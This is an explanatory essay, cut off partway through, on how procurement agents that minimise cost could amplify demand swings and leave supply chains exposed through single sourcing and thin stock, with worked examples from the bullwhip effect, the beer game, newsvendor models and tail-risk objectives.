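# How cost-minimising autonomous procurement agents could amplify supply chain fragility

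## What procurement agents decide and how supply chains become fragile

Procurement is buying what a company needs to operate, such as parts, raw materials and packaging. A procurement agent is software that decides what a company buys, how much, when or from whom. The simplest agents reorder a part when stock runs low. Newer ones use large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and can also compare suppliers and bargain with them. Companies usually ask these agents to keep prices, stock or total cost low.

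Human buyers have long worked towards the same goals, and their supply chains (the sequences of companies that turn raw materials into finished products) have sometimes broken down badly. In such a breakdown, a fire at one plant or a jump in demand can halt production at companies that never dealt with that plant or those customers. The question is whether agents would make these breakdowns more likely or more severe, and which objectives and limits would prevent that.

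### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a car maker needs a small valve for every engine, and its parts warehouse sends about 1,000 valves a week to the assembly plants. The company has to forecast how many valves the plants will need over the coming weeks, then decide how many to order and when. It might order 1,000 every week, or 4,000 every fourth week to save on freight. It also has to choose a supplier whose valves its engineers have approved, and agree a price.

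An agent can take over one of these decisions or all of them. *Flowr* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for supermarket chains in which separate agents handle forecasting, stock monitoring, purchasing and contact with suppliers, but a manager must approve each supplier order. Companies that buy software through Amazon's AWS Marketplace can leave more to an agent by giving it a budget and choosing which purchases still go to a person, as Shao reported in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (2026). A budget of this kind is a guardrail, meaning a hard limit on what an agent may do. Agents also negotiate supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026).

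The order size is hard to get right because valves do not arrive on the day they are ordered. The time between placing an order and receiving the goods is the lead time. If the lead time is six weeks, the warehouse must have 6,000 valves on order to receive 1,000 a week. John Sterman of MIT applies the same arithmetic to a retailer's widgets in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987). Goods ordered but not yet received are the supply line. Orders that the warehouse has received from the plants but not yet filled are its backlog. The inventory position is the stock on hand plus the supply line, minus the backlog.

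Since demand and deliveries both vary, the warehouse also keeps safety stock, which is stock above expected demand, of say 1,500 valves. Under the common order-up-to rule, it orders enough each period to bring its inventory position back to a target, here 7,500 valves (six weeks of expected demand plus the safety stock). At the end of an ordinary week, the warehouse has 1,500 valves on the shelf, no backlog and 5,000 on the way. Its inventory position is 6,500, so it orders 1,000. If the plants had instead asked for 2,800 valves that week, the shelf would be empty, with a backlog of 300 and 5,000 still on the way. The inventory position would be 4,700, so the warehouse would order 2,800.

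Buyers can easily leave the supply line out of this sum. Sterman compares this mistake to a hungry diner ordering another dinner each time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives. A buyer who counted only the stock on the shelf, and found it 400 valves short, would add 400 to the order every week for six weeks until the first extra valves came in. The buyer would then have ordered 2,400 extra valves to fill a gap of 400.

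### Three kinds of agent, and what companies ask of them

Software that applies the order-up-to rule without human approval is a procurement agent of the oldest kind, one that follows a fixed rule. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (2026), a study of language models that reason with simulators, includes the order-up-to rule among its inventory models. It also includes a rule that orders back up to the target only once stock falls below a reorder point. Waiting makes sense when every order carries a fixed charge, such as the price of hiring a lorry. A fixed rule gives the same order whenever the figures are the same, and anyone can check the order by hand.

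A trained policy is software that has learned by trial and error how to place orders, usually in a simulation. It places orders, receives a score based on the resulting costs, and over many runs shifts towards orders that score better. Computer scientists call this method reinforcement learning. Paine (2022), in *Behaviorally Grounded Model-Based and Model Free Cost Reduction*, trained a neural network this way, with no prior model of how orders lead to costs, and compared it with a fixed ordering formula with tuned settings. Unlike a network's settings, the formula's few settings have a plain meaning, such as the share of the supply line that the buyer takes into account.

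An LLM agent is a procurement agent that uses a large language model to make decisions. It receives an instruction and a written account of stock, backlog and recent orders, and replies with an order. A company can use one without training it for purchasing. But the model generates text partly at random, so the same input can lead to different orders, and a single good trial is weak evidence of how the agent will behave.

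The objective is the quantity that an agent is told or trained to minimise or maximise. With an LLM agent it may be a sentence in the instructions, with a trained policy it is the score, and with a fixed rule it lies behind the target that somebody chose beforehand. Four objectives are common:

- Unit price, the amount paid per valve. An agent with this objective alone has no reason to care whether the valves arrive late.
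- Stock level. Less stock frees cash and warehouse space, and an agent can always reach a lower figure by accepting more shortages.
- Holding plus backlog cost, which charges the agent for every unit on the shelf and for every unit that a customer is still waiting for.
- Profit, which takes in sales revenue as well as costs, and so depends on how the company values a lost or late sale.

Whose costs an agent minimises also matters. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) scored agents in some versions of the training on the costs of the whole chain and in others on the costs of their own position in it. A real company mostly sees and pays its own costs. The car maker's accounts do not include the valve maker's overtime, or the idle week at another of the valve maker's customers, unless a contract makes the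 car maker pay for them.

### The beer game

Much of the evidence on ordering comes from the beer game, a simulation in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide only how much to order. According to MIT News, Jay Forrester invented it at MIT more than half a century ago, partly after observing how General Electric struggled to make refrigerators efficiently. Generations of management students have played it, and in newer experiments LLM agents play the four roles.

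Customers order beer from the retailer, the retailer orders from the wholesaler, and so on up to the factory, which can brew any amount. Each round of the game represents a week. A player receives a shipment, fills as much of the incoming order and the backlog as stock allows, records the remaining stock or backlog, and places a new order. Orders going up the chain and beer coming down it both take time to arrive. In Sterman's version, a retailer waits three weeks if the wholesaler has enough in stock, and longer if the wholesaler has run out.

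The usual costs are $0.50 a week for each case in stock and $1.00 a week for each case of backlog, so a shortage costs twice as much as a surplus of the same size. Paine writes the team's score as a sum over all weeks and all four players:

total cost = sum of (1.0 × backlog + 0.5 × stock)

In the classic set-up, each player begins with 12 cases, and holding this stock costs the team $24 a week. Customers order four cases a week at first and eight every week from the fifth week on, but the players do not know this in advance. Only the retailer sees what customers order, and the players may not talk to one another. They all aim to keep the team's total cost down.

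Researchers often change the settings, sometimes including the costs. *EnterpriseBench* (2026), a set of business tests for LLM agents, keeps the costs of 0.5 and 1.0 but runs for 25 weeks, lets demand jump from 100 to 400 units and adds a minimum inventory cost. Comparing totals across versions is therefore of little use.

The game also gives every player exactly one supplier and leaves out price negotiation and disruptions such as a brewery fire. It can show how a buyer handles delay and uncertain demand, but not whether the same buyer would have kept a second source of valves.

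### Fragility, and three ways to increase it

A supply chain or network is fragile if a small shock causes a large loss of output. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2022) uses a narrower definition for its mathematics, under which a network is fragile if its total output is very sensitive to small shocks that hit the whole network at once. *Networks and Economic Fragility* (Elliott and Golub, 2022) also includes cascades, in which a local failure spreads from one company to others that depend on it. For example, an engine valve may cost a few dollars, but a car maker without it cannot finish engines and soon stops buying seats and tyres as well.

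A fragile supply chain can be cheaper on average than a robust one. Suppose one way of buying valves costs 100 every year, and another costs 90 in nineteen years out of twenty and 250 in the other. The second averages 98 a year and looks like the better bargain, especially after five years at 90. But its tail cost, the cost in the rare worst outcomes, is 250 rather than 100. Conversely, a company with overflowing warehouses and three suppliers for every part may be wasteful but very hard to stop.

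An agent could make a supply chain more fragile in three ways. One is through the size of its orders. If the car maker's orders swing more than its own need for valves, the valve maker sees a boom and then a slump that car buyers did not cause, and may pass on a larger swing to the foundry that supplies its metal. This growth of order swings from the customer towards the factory is called the bullwhip effect. Suppliers furthest from the customer run out of capacity at the peaks and lay people off in the troughs, which leaves them less able to absorb a real shock. The effect is usually measured by the bullwhip ratio, which is the variance (a standard measure of spread) of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand. A ratio above one means that the company's orders swing more than customer demand.

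The choice of suppliers can also make a supply chain fragile. Single sourcing means buying an input from one supplier, and multisourcing means buying it from two or more. A second valve supplier costs money because engineers must test its product, and each supplier gets a smaller order and offers a smaller discount. An agent that compares prices will register those costs every month, but the benefit appears only when the first supplier fails. Two suppliers also protect the car maker less than they seem to if both buy their castings from the same foundry. Elliott and Golub single out this weakness, which a list of direct suppliers does not show.

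The last way supply chains become fragile is through too little stock. Just-in-time means running with very little stock and frequent small deliveries. It saves storage and cash, but it shortens the time a plant can keep working after deliveries stop. With 1,500 valves on the shelf, the car maker has a week and a half to find a remedy, but with 200 it has little more than a day. *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* (2026) treats precautionary stocks as such buffers and argues that competition pushes companies to economise on them because holding stock costs money. An agent with a stock target would apply the same pressure to every part every day.

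The routes can also work against each other. A larger safety stock protects the plant, but if every buyer builds one in the same month, the valve maker faces the kind of surge in orders seen in the bullwhip effect.

A wider problem could arise when many buyers act alike. Human purchasing managers have different habits, so some of their errors cancel out, as when one orders too much in the same week that another orders too little. Companies that rent the same agent, or use agents built on the same language model, might respond to the same news with the same order, or move to the same cheapest supplier within days of each other. Each company could hold contracts with two suppliers while the whole industry came to depend on the same two factories. A thousand copies of a steady buyer would presumably calm a market, so similarity is not harmful in itself. But tests of one agent in one company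 can miss the most important effect, which is that of many agents acting alike.

### Worse than what?

The fair test of a procurement agent is whether it does worse than the people or simple rules it replaces, since an agent that buys imperfectly may still buy better than they did. In the fifty-week classroom game that MIT News describes, the best possible score is $200, while the average team finishes with costs of around $2,000. An agent that ran up $1,000 would have five times the best possible score but about half the average team's costs.

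Procurement agents need to be compared with both people and simple rules. Long and colleagues compare LLM agents with teams of students who played under the same conditions, whereas *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* (2017) compares a trained policy with players who all follow an order-up-to rule. An agent could beat the students but lose to the rule, in which case a company should use the rule. For supplier choice, the relevant comparison is with a purchasing manager, who may have a bonus for savings and may already have dropped the company's second valve supplier. Software that makes the same choice for the same part adds no new fragility, but it might if it made that choice for ten thousand parts in an afternoon.

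The comparison has to cover bad weeks as well as ordinary ones. A human buyer who sees an absurd order on the screen can phone the supplier before sending it, but an average over quiet weeks doesn't measure the benefit of that check. An average also doesn't show the one run in thirty in which an agent orders far too much, so Long and colleagues report the most expensive of thirty identical runs alongside the mean.

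## How ordering rules amplify demand swings in theory

A buyer that follows a sensible ordering rule without arithmetic errors can still place orders that swing more than the demand it receives. A procurement agent that only removed human error would therefore leave part of the bullwhip effect in place.

The valve warehouse described earlier did not amplify demand swings because its target never moved. Each order equalled the latest demand, so its bullwhip ratio was exactly one. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) gives four conditions under which a fixed target is the cheapest choice: the buyer has no need to forecast from past demand, the supplier can always deliver in full after a fixed lead time, an order carries no fixed charge, and the price never changes. If any one of these conditions is dropped, a cost-minimising buyer's orders can swing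 more than demand. The paper therefore identifies four causes of the bullwhip effect: forecasting, rationing, batching and price changes.

### How a forecast enlarges an order

Most buyers have to estimate their average demand from recent weeks. Each new estimate changes their target stock level, and they adjust their next order by the difference. In *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) calculated how much this adds to the swings in orders, and they gave the derivation in a book chapter, *The Bullwhip Effect*.

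Their buyer forecasts weekly demand as the average of the last p weeks. The target is L weeks of forecast demand, where L is the lead time, counted so that an order placed at the end of one week arrives at the start of the week L weeks later. With L = 2, an order sent on Friday evening arrives on the Monday after next. Leaving safety stock aside for the moment, each week's order has two parts:

order = latest demand + change in the target

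When the latest week enters the average, the oldest week drops out. The forecast changes by the difference between the two weeks divided by p, and the target changes by L times as much. So:

order = (1 + L/p) × latest demand − (L/p) × demand in the week that dropped out

If demand in one week is independent of demand in another, the variances of the two terms add up, each multiplied by the square of its coefficient:

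bullwhip ratio = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

For L = 2 and p = 5, the coefficients are 1.4 and 0.4, and the ratio is 1.96 + 0.16 = 2.12. Suppose these values apply to valves the car maker buys from a nearby supplier, and the plants take 1,500 valves one week instead of 1,000. The forecast rises by 100 and the target by 200, so the warehouse orders 1,700. Five weeks later the busy week drops out of the average, the target falls by 200, and the warehouse orders only 800, although the plants are still taking 1,000.

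Chen and colleagues state the result as a lower bound, which is exact when the target is a simple multiple of the forecast. A buyer who also recalculates safety stock from recent forecast errors may produce larger swings. Because the formula sometimes gives a negative order, Chen and colleagues assume that the buyer can return unwanted goods free of charge, and they report that this assumption made little difference in their simulations.

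The ratio depends only on L divided by p. When L = 2, a buyer who reacts only to the latest week has a ratio of 13. A buyer who averages twenty weeks has a ratio of 1.22 but is slow to notice a real change in demand. With the original six-week lead time and a five-week average, the car maker's ratio would be 6.28, and it would have to average fifteen weeks of demand to bring the ratio back to 2.12.

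The forecasting method also matters. Exponential smoothing is a weighted average that gives the newest week the most weight and older weeks progressively less. Chen and colleagues compared it with a plain average, after adjusting the two so that their forecasts were equally accurate. In the example, exponential smoothing raises the ratio from 2.12 to about 2.87. An agent scored only on forecast accuracy would have no reason to prefer the plain average, even though it leads to steadier orders. Chen and colleagues also found that a buyer who allows for a trend when demand has none places even more variable orders, because the buyer has to estimate one more quantity from noisy data. Software that is too quick to fit patterns could amplify swings in the same way.

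### Is the buyer being foolish after all?

One could object that this buyer is making a mistake. If average demand never changes, every adjustment to the target is a reaction to noise, and a buyer who knew this would keep the target fixed.

Lee and colleagues model a buyer who knows exactly how demand behaves and minimises the expected cost of purchases, stock and shortages. In their model, part of any surge in demand carries over into the next period. They prove that this buyer's orders still vary more than demand. After a surge, the buyer orders more than it has just sold because it rightly expects part of the surge to continue. Longer lead times increase this extra variation. If half of each surge carries over, their formula gives a bullwhip ratio of 1.75 when goods arrive immediately and 2.31 when they take one period.

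The proof covers only demand in which surges persist. If a quiet week usually follows a busy one, the same formula gives a ratio below one, so even a perfect forecaster amplifies swings in some kinds of demand and dampens them in others.

Sterman blamed the swings in the beer game largely on players who forget the supply line. Lee and colleagues agree that this happens but add that players who don't know the demand pattern have good reason to treat a surge as a sign of future demand. A procurement agent that always counts the supply line would avoid the error Sterman described, but forecasting would still amplify demand swings. These formulas also don't cover buyers who apply no consistent rule, such as the LLM agents that Long and colleagues found ordering differently in repeated runs with the same demand.

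### Four companies in a row

In a longer chain, each company may see only its immediate customer's orders and treat them as demand. The wholesaler then forecasts from the retailer's orders, which already swing more than customer demand, and the distributor forecasts from the wholesaler's. Chen and colleagues show that the lower bounds on each company's amplification multiply along the chain. For four companies, each with L = 2 and p = 5, the variance of the factory's orders is at least 2.12⁴ (about 20) times that of customer demand.

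If all four companies see customer demand and use the same forecast, their lead times add up instead. The fourth company's formula is then the same as for one company with L = 8, which gives 1 + 3.2 + 5.12 = 9.32.

| Company | Ratio if each sees only its customer's orders (at least) | Ratio if all see customer demand |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Wholesaler | 4.49 | 3.88 |
| Distributor | 9.53 | 6.28 |
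| Factory | 20.2 | 9.32 |

Sharing sales data therefore removes more than half of the factory's variance in this example, but a good deal of amplification remains because every company still has to adjust its own target when the common forecast changes.

The figure of 20 is a minimum. A high order at one company leads to a low one five weeks later, just as the next company is also correcting its forecast, so the swings reinforce each other. Multiplying out the orders of all four companies gives a ratio of about 38. Free returns are a strong assumption for large surges. After the single surge of 500 valves, the factory would at one stage have to cut its usual order of 1,000 by about 2,200, which means returning about 1,200 valves. After a surge of 100 valves, the cut would be about 440, and the factory would not have to return any.

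Agents could make it easy to pass sales data up the chain, if companies were willing to share them. But Lee and colleagues warn that companies with the same data can still produce needless swings in orders if they forecast in different ways. They suggest letting one company forecast and order for the others. Under vendor-managed inventory, for example, a supplier decides when to restock its customer's shelves.

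### Batches and bargains

Batching means saving up demand and ordering it all at once. Suppose the plants' weekly use of valves averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of 100. If the warehouse orders about 4,000 valves every fourth week and none in between, the variance of its orders is about 300 times that of the plants' demand. This amplification is far larger than the amplification from forecasting. But it does less harm than its size suggests, because a supplier who knows the schedule can make 1,000 valves a week and store them.

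When several buyers share a supplier, the timing of their orders affects how much its demand varies. If four car makers each order 4,000 valves every fourth week and take turns, the valve maker receives orders for 4,000 valves every week. If they all order in the same week, it receives orders for 16,000 valves and then none for three weeks. Lee and colleagues prove that ordering in the same week produces the greatest variance and evenly spread ordering the least, with random timing in between. They report that some manufacturers receive more than 70% of a month's orders in the last week because many customers run their planning software on a monthly cycle. Procurement agents with the same default schedule could bunch their orders in the same way.

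Companies batch partly because each order costs money to process. In a companion article for managers, *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), Lee and colleagues cite a General Electric system that cut the cost of a purchase order from $50 to $5. In the textbook formula, the cheapest batch size is proportional to the square root of the cost per order, so such a saving shrinks the batch to about a third of its original size. Agents that order at almost no cost could shrink it further, which is the clearest way automation might weaken the bullwhip effect.

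Freight costs can cancel this gain. If a full lorry costs much less per valve than a half-empty one, the warehouse will still wait until it can fill a lorry. Lee and colleagues describe manufacturers that let customers fill a lorry with a mixture of products, so that each product travels more often in smaller amounts. Planning such loads across thousands of parts is tedious for people and would suit software well.

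A price-minimising agent would instead place larger, less frequent orders. If the valve maker offers 3% off for orders of 8,000, an agent told to minimise unit price will order 8,000 valves every eight weeks, however little each order costs to send.

Promotions have a similar effect. Lee and colleagues study a buyer whose supplier switches unpredictably between a high and a low price, and show that the cheapest policy uses two stock targets, one for each price. In their illustration, the buyer fills up to 100 units when the price is low. When the price is high, it orders only if stock falls below 30, and then only enough to return to 30. Orders vary more than sales, even though customers buy at random around a constant average.

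How far ahead such a buyer should stock up depends on storage costs. If valves usually cost $5.00, a promotion takes off $0.50 and storing a valve costs $0.05 a week, it pays to buy up to ten weeks' supply. An agent that minimises only unit price ignores storage costs, so only a budget or a full warehouse would limit its order. A total-cost objective helps only if the cost figures are complete, and Lee and colleagues note that conventional accounts can hide the storage, handling and premium freight costs of stocking up. A supplier can remove the incentive to stock up by charging a steady low price, as Procter & Gamble and other grocery manufacturers began to do in the 1990s.

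### Asking for more than one needs

Rationing gives buyers a reason to order more than they need. Suppose a supplier has 80 units, two buyers need 50 each, and the supplier divides its stock in proportion to their orders. If both order 50, each gets 40. If one orders 75 instead, it gets 75/125 of the 80 units, which is 48, and the other gets 32.

The second buyer can respond by ordering 75 too. Each then gets 40 again, but the supplier has orders for 150 units when the buyers need only 100. A buyer would have to order 125 to get its full 50 while the other orders 75. If large orders carry no penalty, the escalation has no natural end.

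In Lee and colleagues' model, buyers don't know in advance how much the supplier will produce. A buyer who exaggerates its order may receive all of it and have to pay for the surplus, which limits how much buyers exaggerate. Lee and colleagues prove that buyers still order more than they would if supply were certain. Because buyers exaggerate only when they expect a shortage, orders stay close to real need in quiet periods and exceed it in busy ones.

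An agent gains from inflating an order if it is charged for backlog, especially if a shortage costs twice as much as a surplus, but not if it only minimises unit price. Lee and colleagues recount that during perceived shortages of memory chips in the 1980s, customers placed duplicate orders with several suppliers, bought from whichever delivered first and cancelled the rest. Automation makes this easier, since agents could do it for every scarce part within seconds if cancelling were free.

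Suppliers can discourage inflated orders by changing their rules. If the supplier in the example divides its 80 units according to past sales, and the two buyers have sold equal amounts, each gets 40 whatever it orders. General Motors has long rationed cars to its dealers this way. Lee and colleagues also describe a contract under which a buyer submits a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. The buyer may change the figure by up to 30% four weeks later and by up to 15% four weeks after that, when it becomes a binding order. Such a contract limits how much a buyer can change its order, whether a person or an agent places it.

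### Closing only part of the gap

Theory also offers a remedy that a buyer can apply alone. *Taming the bullwhip effect whilst watching customer service* (Disney, Farasyn and colleagues, 2006) studies a buyer who each period orders the expected demand plus a fraction *a* of any gap between target and actual stock, counting orders not yet delivered. The usual order-up-to rule closes the whole gap at once (*a* = 1).

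Suppose the plants need 1,000 valves a week on average and take 1,500 in one week. With a = 1 the warehouse orders 1,500. With a = 0.5 it orders 1,250, then 1,125 the week after, and so on back towards 1,000. When demand is steady and independent and the buyer knows its mean, the rule simplifies to:

order = a × latest demand + (1 − a) × previous order

In the long run, the variance of orders, V, is the same every week. If the variance of demand is D, then V = a²D + (1 − a)²V. Solving for V/D gives a bullwhip ratio of a/(2 − a), which is one third for a = 0.5.

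Smoothing orders makes stock more variable, because stock absorbs the swings in demand that orders no longer pass on. For a lead time of T periods, the variance of stock divided by the variance of demand is 1 + T + (1 − a)²/(a(2 − a)). Disney and colleagues calculate this ratio for T = 2 and demand averaging 500 units with a standard deviation of 100, along with the safety stock the buyer needs to supply 99.5% of demand from stock.

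| Fraction of gap closed (a) | Bullwhip ratio | Stock variance ÷ demand variance | Safety stock (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 316 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 3.33 | 332 |
| 1/6 | 0.09 | 5.27 | 438 |
| 1/20 | 0.03 | 12.26 | 723 |

The first reductions in order variance take little extra stock. Sixteen extra units remove two thirds of the variance. Removing about 90% takes extra stock equal to roughly a quarter of a period's demand, which is 39% more safety stock than before.

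The rule is risky if average demand shifts and the buyer doesn't notice. Suppose the plants' use of valves rises permanently from 1,000 to 1,500 a week while the warehouse's forecast stays at 1,000. With a = 1/6, its orders reach 1,500 only when its inventory position is 3,000 valves below target. The safety stock would be gone long before that. A smoothing buyer therefore needs a forecast that responds to lasting changes, and that forecast brings back some amplification.

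A company minimising its own cost may reject smoothing even where it works well. With steady, independent demand, a = 1 gives the least variable stock, and any smaller fraction means more safety stock or more shortages. The savings from steadier orders go mainly to the supplier. An agent trained on its own company's holding and backlog costs would therefore learn to close the whole gap. With some kinds of persistent demand it would learn to over-react, since Disney and colleagues find that stock then varies least when a is above one. For most of the correlated demand patterns they examine, however, smoothing makes both orders and stock vary less than under the usual rule, so a selfish buyer would adopt it.

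A buyer might also accept smoothing if changing its own orders is costly, for instance because large deliveries need extra warehouse staff. Disney and colleagues add that a supplier with steadier orders can probably offer shorter lead times and may compensate the buyer. Suppose the extra stock costs the car maker $60 a week and steadier orders save the valve maker $200. Any discount worth between $60 and $200 a week would leave both better off. But the contract would have to tie the discount to the pattern of orders. Otherwise, an agent minimising the car maker's costs would keep the discount and save another $60 a week by going back to a = 1.

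## When theory favours one supplier and little stock

Steady orders do not help a plant whose only supplier has stopped delivering. Spare stock or a second supplier would help, but a company that minimises its own expected cost will often do without them. That choice will often be right on the company's own figures, and an agent that makes it has not malfunctioned.

### How the cost of a shortage sets the stock

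The standard model of safety stock is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Let h be the cost of having one unit too many and p the cost of being one unit short. An extra unit costs h if demand is low enough to leave it on the shelf, and saves p if demand is higher. It pays to add units until the expected cost equals the expected saving. *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) gives the resulting condition for the best stock level Q:

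probability that demand is no more than Q = p/(p + h)

The same ratio sets the best target for an order-up-to rule if unfilled orders wait as backlog and the buyer counts demand over the whole lead time. In the beer game, p is $1.00 and h is $0.50, so the ratio is two thirds. A player who minimised cost against steady random demand would run short in about one week in three.

Suppose the car maker's demand for valves over the six-week lead time follows a bell curve with a mean of 6,000 and a standard deviation of 500, and that storing a valve costs $0.05 a week. The best safety stock then depends on how much a missing valve costs.

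| Cost of being one valve short for a week | Ratio | Safety stock (valves) |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.999 | 1,545 |
| $5 | 0.990 | 1,165 |
| $0.50 | 0.909 | 668 |
| $0.10 | 0.667 | 215 |
| $0.05 | 0.500 | 0 |
| $0.01 | 0.167 | −484 |

When shortages are expensive, errors in estimating their cost change the ratio little. Putting the cost at $5 when it is really $50 removes only a quarter of the safety stock. At one cent, though, the target falls below expected demand, and the warehouse runs short in five weeks out of six. With no shortage cost at all, the ratio is zero and ordering nothing minimises cost. *A new generalized newsvendor model with random demand* (2020) shows that in a broader version of the problem, the best order also shrinks towards zero as the shortage cost becomes small relative to the cost of excess.

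Few companies would give an agent such a bare objective. They would add a guardrail, such as requiring stock to cover demand in 98% of weeks, which amounts to setting p at 49 times h. A more likely mistake is to take p from the purchasing department's books. A missing valve can stop an engine line, but that cost appears in the plant's accounts, so an agent that counts only late fees and express freight will end up several rows too low in the table.

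The agent also needs data on how demand varies, which a company with thin stock may lack. A shop that stocks 100 units a week and always sells out has the same sales figures whether its customers wanted 110 or 300. Hssaine and Sinclair (2024), in *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem*, prove that if past stock never reached the best level, no method can guarantee the lowest possible cost, even with unlimited data. Their method first estimates how often demand fell below the largest past stock. If that share is clearly too low, it orders a compromise amount that guards against the worst demand consistent with the records. An agent without such a check could trim stock, retrain on the lower sales that followed, and trim again. The valve warehouse is safer here because the plants' unfilled orders stay on record as backlog.

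### A backup supplier that does not pay

Safety stock of this size covers ordinary swings in demand. Losing a supplier for two months is a different risk, and Chopra, Reinhardt and Mohan (2007) argue in *The Importance of Decoupling Recurrent and Disruption Risks in a Supply Chain* that companies should plan for the two separately.

Suppose the car maker buys all its engine blocks from one foundry. The foundry has a 3% chance each year of failing for eight weeks. Each week of failure costs the car maker $100,000. The car maker could keep a backup foundry ready for $25,000 a year, which would cut the loss to $40,000 a week.

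A failure costs $800,000 without the backup and $320,000 with it, so the backup saves $480,000 per failure. At a 3% yearly chance of failure, the expected saving is $14,400 a year, less than the $25,000 a year the backup costs. An agent that minimises expected cost would refuse the backup unless the yearly chance of failure exceeded 25,000/480,000, or about 5.2%.

| | No backup | Backup |
|---|---|---|
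| Year without a failure | $0 | $25,000 |
| Year with a failure | $800,000 | $345,000 |
| Average over all years | $24,000 | $34,600 |
| Average over the worst 5% of years | $480,000 | $217,000 |

Now suppose that the car maker's customers lose as much from a failure as the car maker does, with or without the backup. The backup then saves the car maker and its customers a total of $28,800 a year, $3,800 more than it costs. The car maker still counts only its own $14,400 and refuses to pay for it. Customers could change its mind by contributing between $10,600 and $14,400 a year, but they would first have to know that the car maker had only one foundry. The gap between the total saving and the car maker's own saving widens if losses spread through a network to companies that have no contract with the car maker.

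### Minimising the cost of bad years

Changing an agent's objective from average cost to tail cost can make it accept the backup. The usual measure of tail cost is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst outcomes, up to a chosen share of all outcomes. Here the worst 5% of years consist of the 3% with a failure and another 2% without one. Without the backup, the average cost in those years is (3 × $800,000 + 2 × $0)/5 = $480,000. With it, the average is (3 × $345,000 + 2 × $25,000)/5 = $217,000, so the agent accepts.

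This objective gives a rare failure twenty times its usual weight, so the agent would keep the backup as long as the yearly chance of failure exceeded 0.26%. At one failure in 300 years, it would still pay $25,000 a year to avoid an average yearly loss of $1,600. A company that finds this excessive can base the objective on a larger share of the worst years. With the worst 20%, the threshold rises to about 1%. Someone has to choose this share, which determines how much insurance the agent buys.

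It matters just as much whether the tail measures profit or mismatch cost (the cost of surpluses and shortages). Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *Beyond Expected Profit*, note that the two can lead to different orders. In their model, a seller who runs out has had one of the best possible days, because every unit sold at a profit, and the worst day is one with a full shelf and few customers. An agent that looked only at the worst 5% of profits would therefore order less. If p/(p + h) is 0.99, this agent's best stock in the model covers demand on only about 5% of days, compared with 99% for an agent that maximises average profit. Such caution protects a seller of seasonal goods from write-offs, but it would be disastrous for an engine plant, where a tail objective has to include the cost of a stopped line.

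*MORSE* (2025), a study of trained supply chain agents, warns that maximising the expected return gives no protection against rare, high-impact events. In simulation, the gains from training agents to limit their worst outcomes vary. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes inventory policies with a CVaR limit added to the profit objective, which did much better in the worst cases, often with a small loss on average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a smaller gain for an agent facing a demand spike in about one period in five. Its average return in the worst 5% of runs improved from −57.5 to −55.3, with no loss in the overall average. Both results concern jumps in demand, which are easier to train for than a supplier failure that occurs once in thirty years.

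### Stock, a second supplier or an emergency order

The car maker could also protect itself with stock. *On the Value of Mitigation and Contingency Strategies for Managing Supply Chain* (Tomlin, 2006) compares the options for a company that can buy from a cheap supplier that sometimes fails and a more expensive one that does not. The company can hold stock, buy everything from the reliable supplier, or accept the risk. If the reliable supplier can raise its output quickly, the company can also wait and move its orders there when the cheap supplier fails.

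Tomlin finds that the best choice depends on how much of the time the cheap supplier is working and on how long and how frequent its failures are. For the same total downtime, holding stock suits short, frequent failures, while buying from the reliable supplier becomes more attractive as failures grow longer and rarer.

In the engine block example, suppose that storing a week's supply costs $5,000 a year. If an eight-week failure has a 3% annual chance, each week of stock saves 3% of $100,000, or $3,000 a year, which is less than it costs. If failures instead last one week and have a 24% annual chance, average downtime is the same and the backup foundry still saves $14,400 a year, but a single week of stock now saves $24,000 a year. A cost-minimising agent would therefore protect the plant well against one-week failures that happen about every four years, but leave it exposed to a rarer failure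 that could shut it for eight weeks.

The same agent may hold more stock of small parts. A week's supply of valves costs $2,600 a year to store, so the agent would hold the full eight weeks if a failure in valve supply were as long, likely and costly as one in engine block supply. An agent that minimised tail cost would also store eight weeks of engine blocks, if it had the space, because spending $40,000 a year would eliminate the loss from a failure.

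Tomlin also proves that a company minimising expected cost will use at most one defence when the cheap supplier has unlimited capacity and the reliable one cannot raise its output. The company either holds stock, buys only from the reliable supplier, or accepts the risk of disruption. Combining stock with partial orders from the reliable supplier can be best if the cheap supplier's capacity is limited or the company is averse to risk.

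Rerouting after a failure is often part of the cheapest plan, and Tomlin finds that it can cut costs significantly. Suppose another foundry charges no annual fee, needs two weeks to start, and would then reduce the car maker's loss from $100,000 to $70,000 a week. Using it would save $180,000 per failure, or $5,400 a year on average, so even a strict cost minimiser would accept the arrangement. But the foundry must have spare capacity when the failure happens, and the failed foundry's other customers will want that capacity too. Tomlin also finds that, for a given amount of downtime, protection bought in advance tends to be better than rerouting if failures are rare.

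### When a second supplier adds risk

Theory gives some support to agents that rank suppliers by price. *A Newsvendor's Procurement Problem when Suppliers Are Unreliable* shows that a cost-minimising buyer orders from a supplier only if it also orders from every cheaper one, however reliable the more expensive supplier is. Reliability affects only how much the buyer orders from each. The buyer orders more in total than it would from perfectly reliable suppliers, yet its customers get worse service.

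This rule assumes that suppliers fail independently. In *Procurement Strategies with Unreliable Suppliers under Correlated Random Yields*, Dong, Geng and colleagues show that the rule can be wrong when suppliers tend to fall short together. They mention the 2015 bird flu outbreak, which left American food companies short of eggs although they bought from several producers. When two suppliers' shortfalls are strongly correlated, the best plan may be to buy only from the more reliable one, even if it costs more per unit delivered. An agent that worked down a price list would add a supplier that tends to fall short at the same time as the one it already has.

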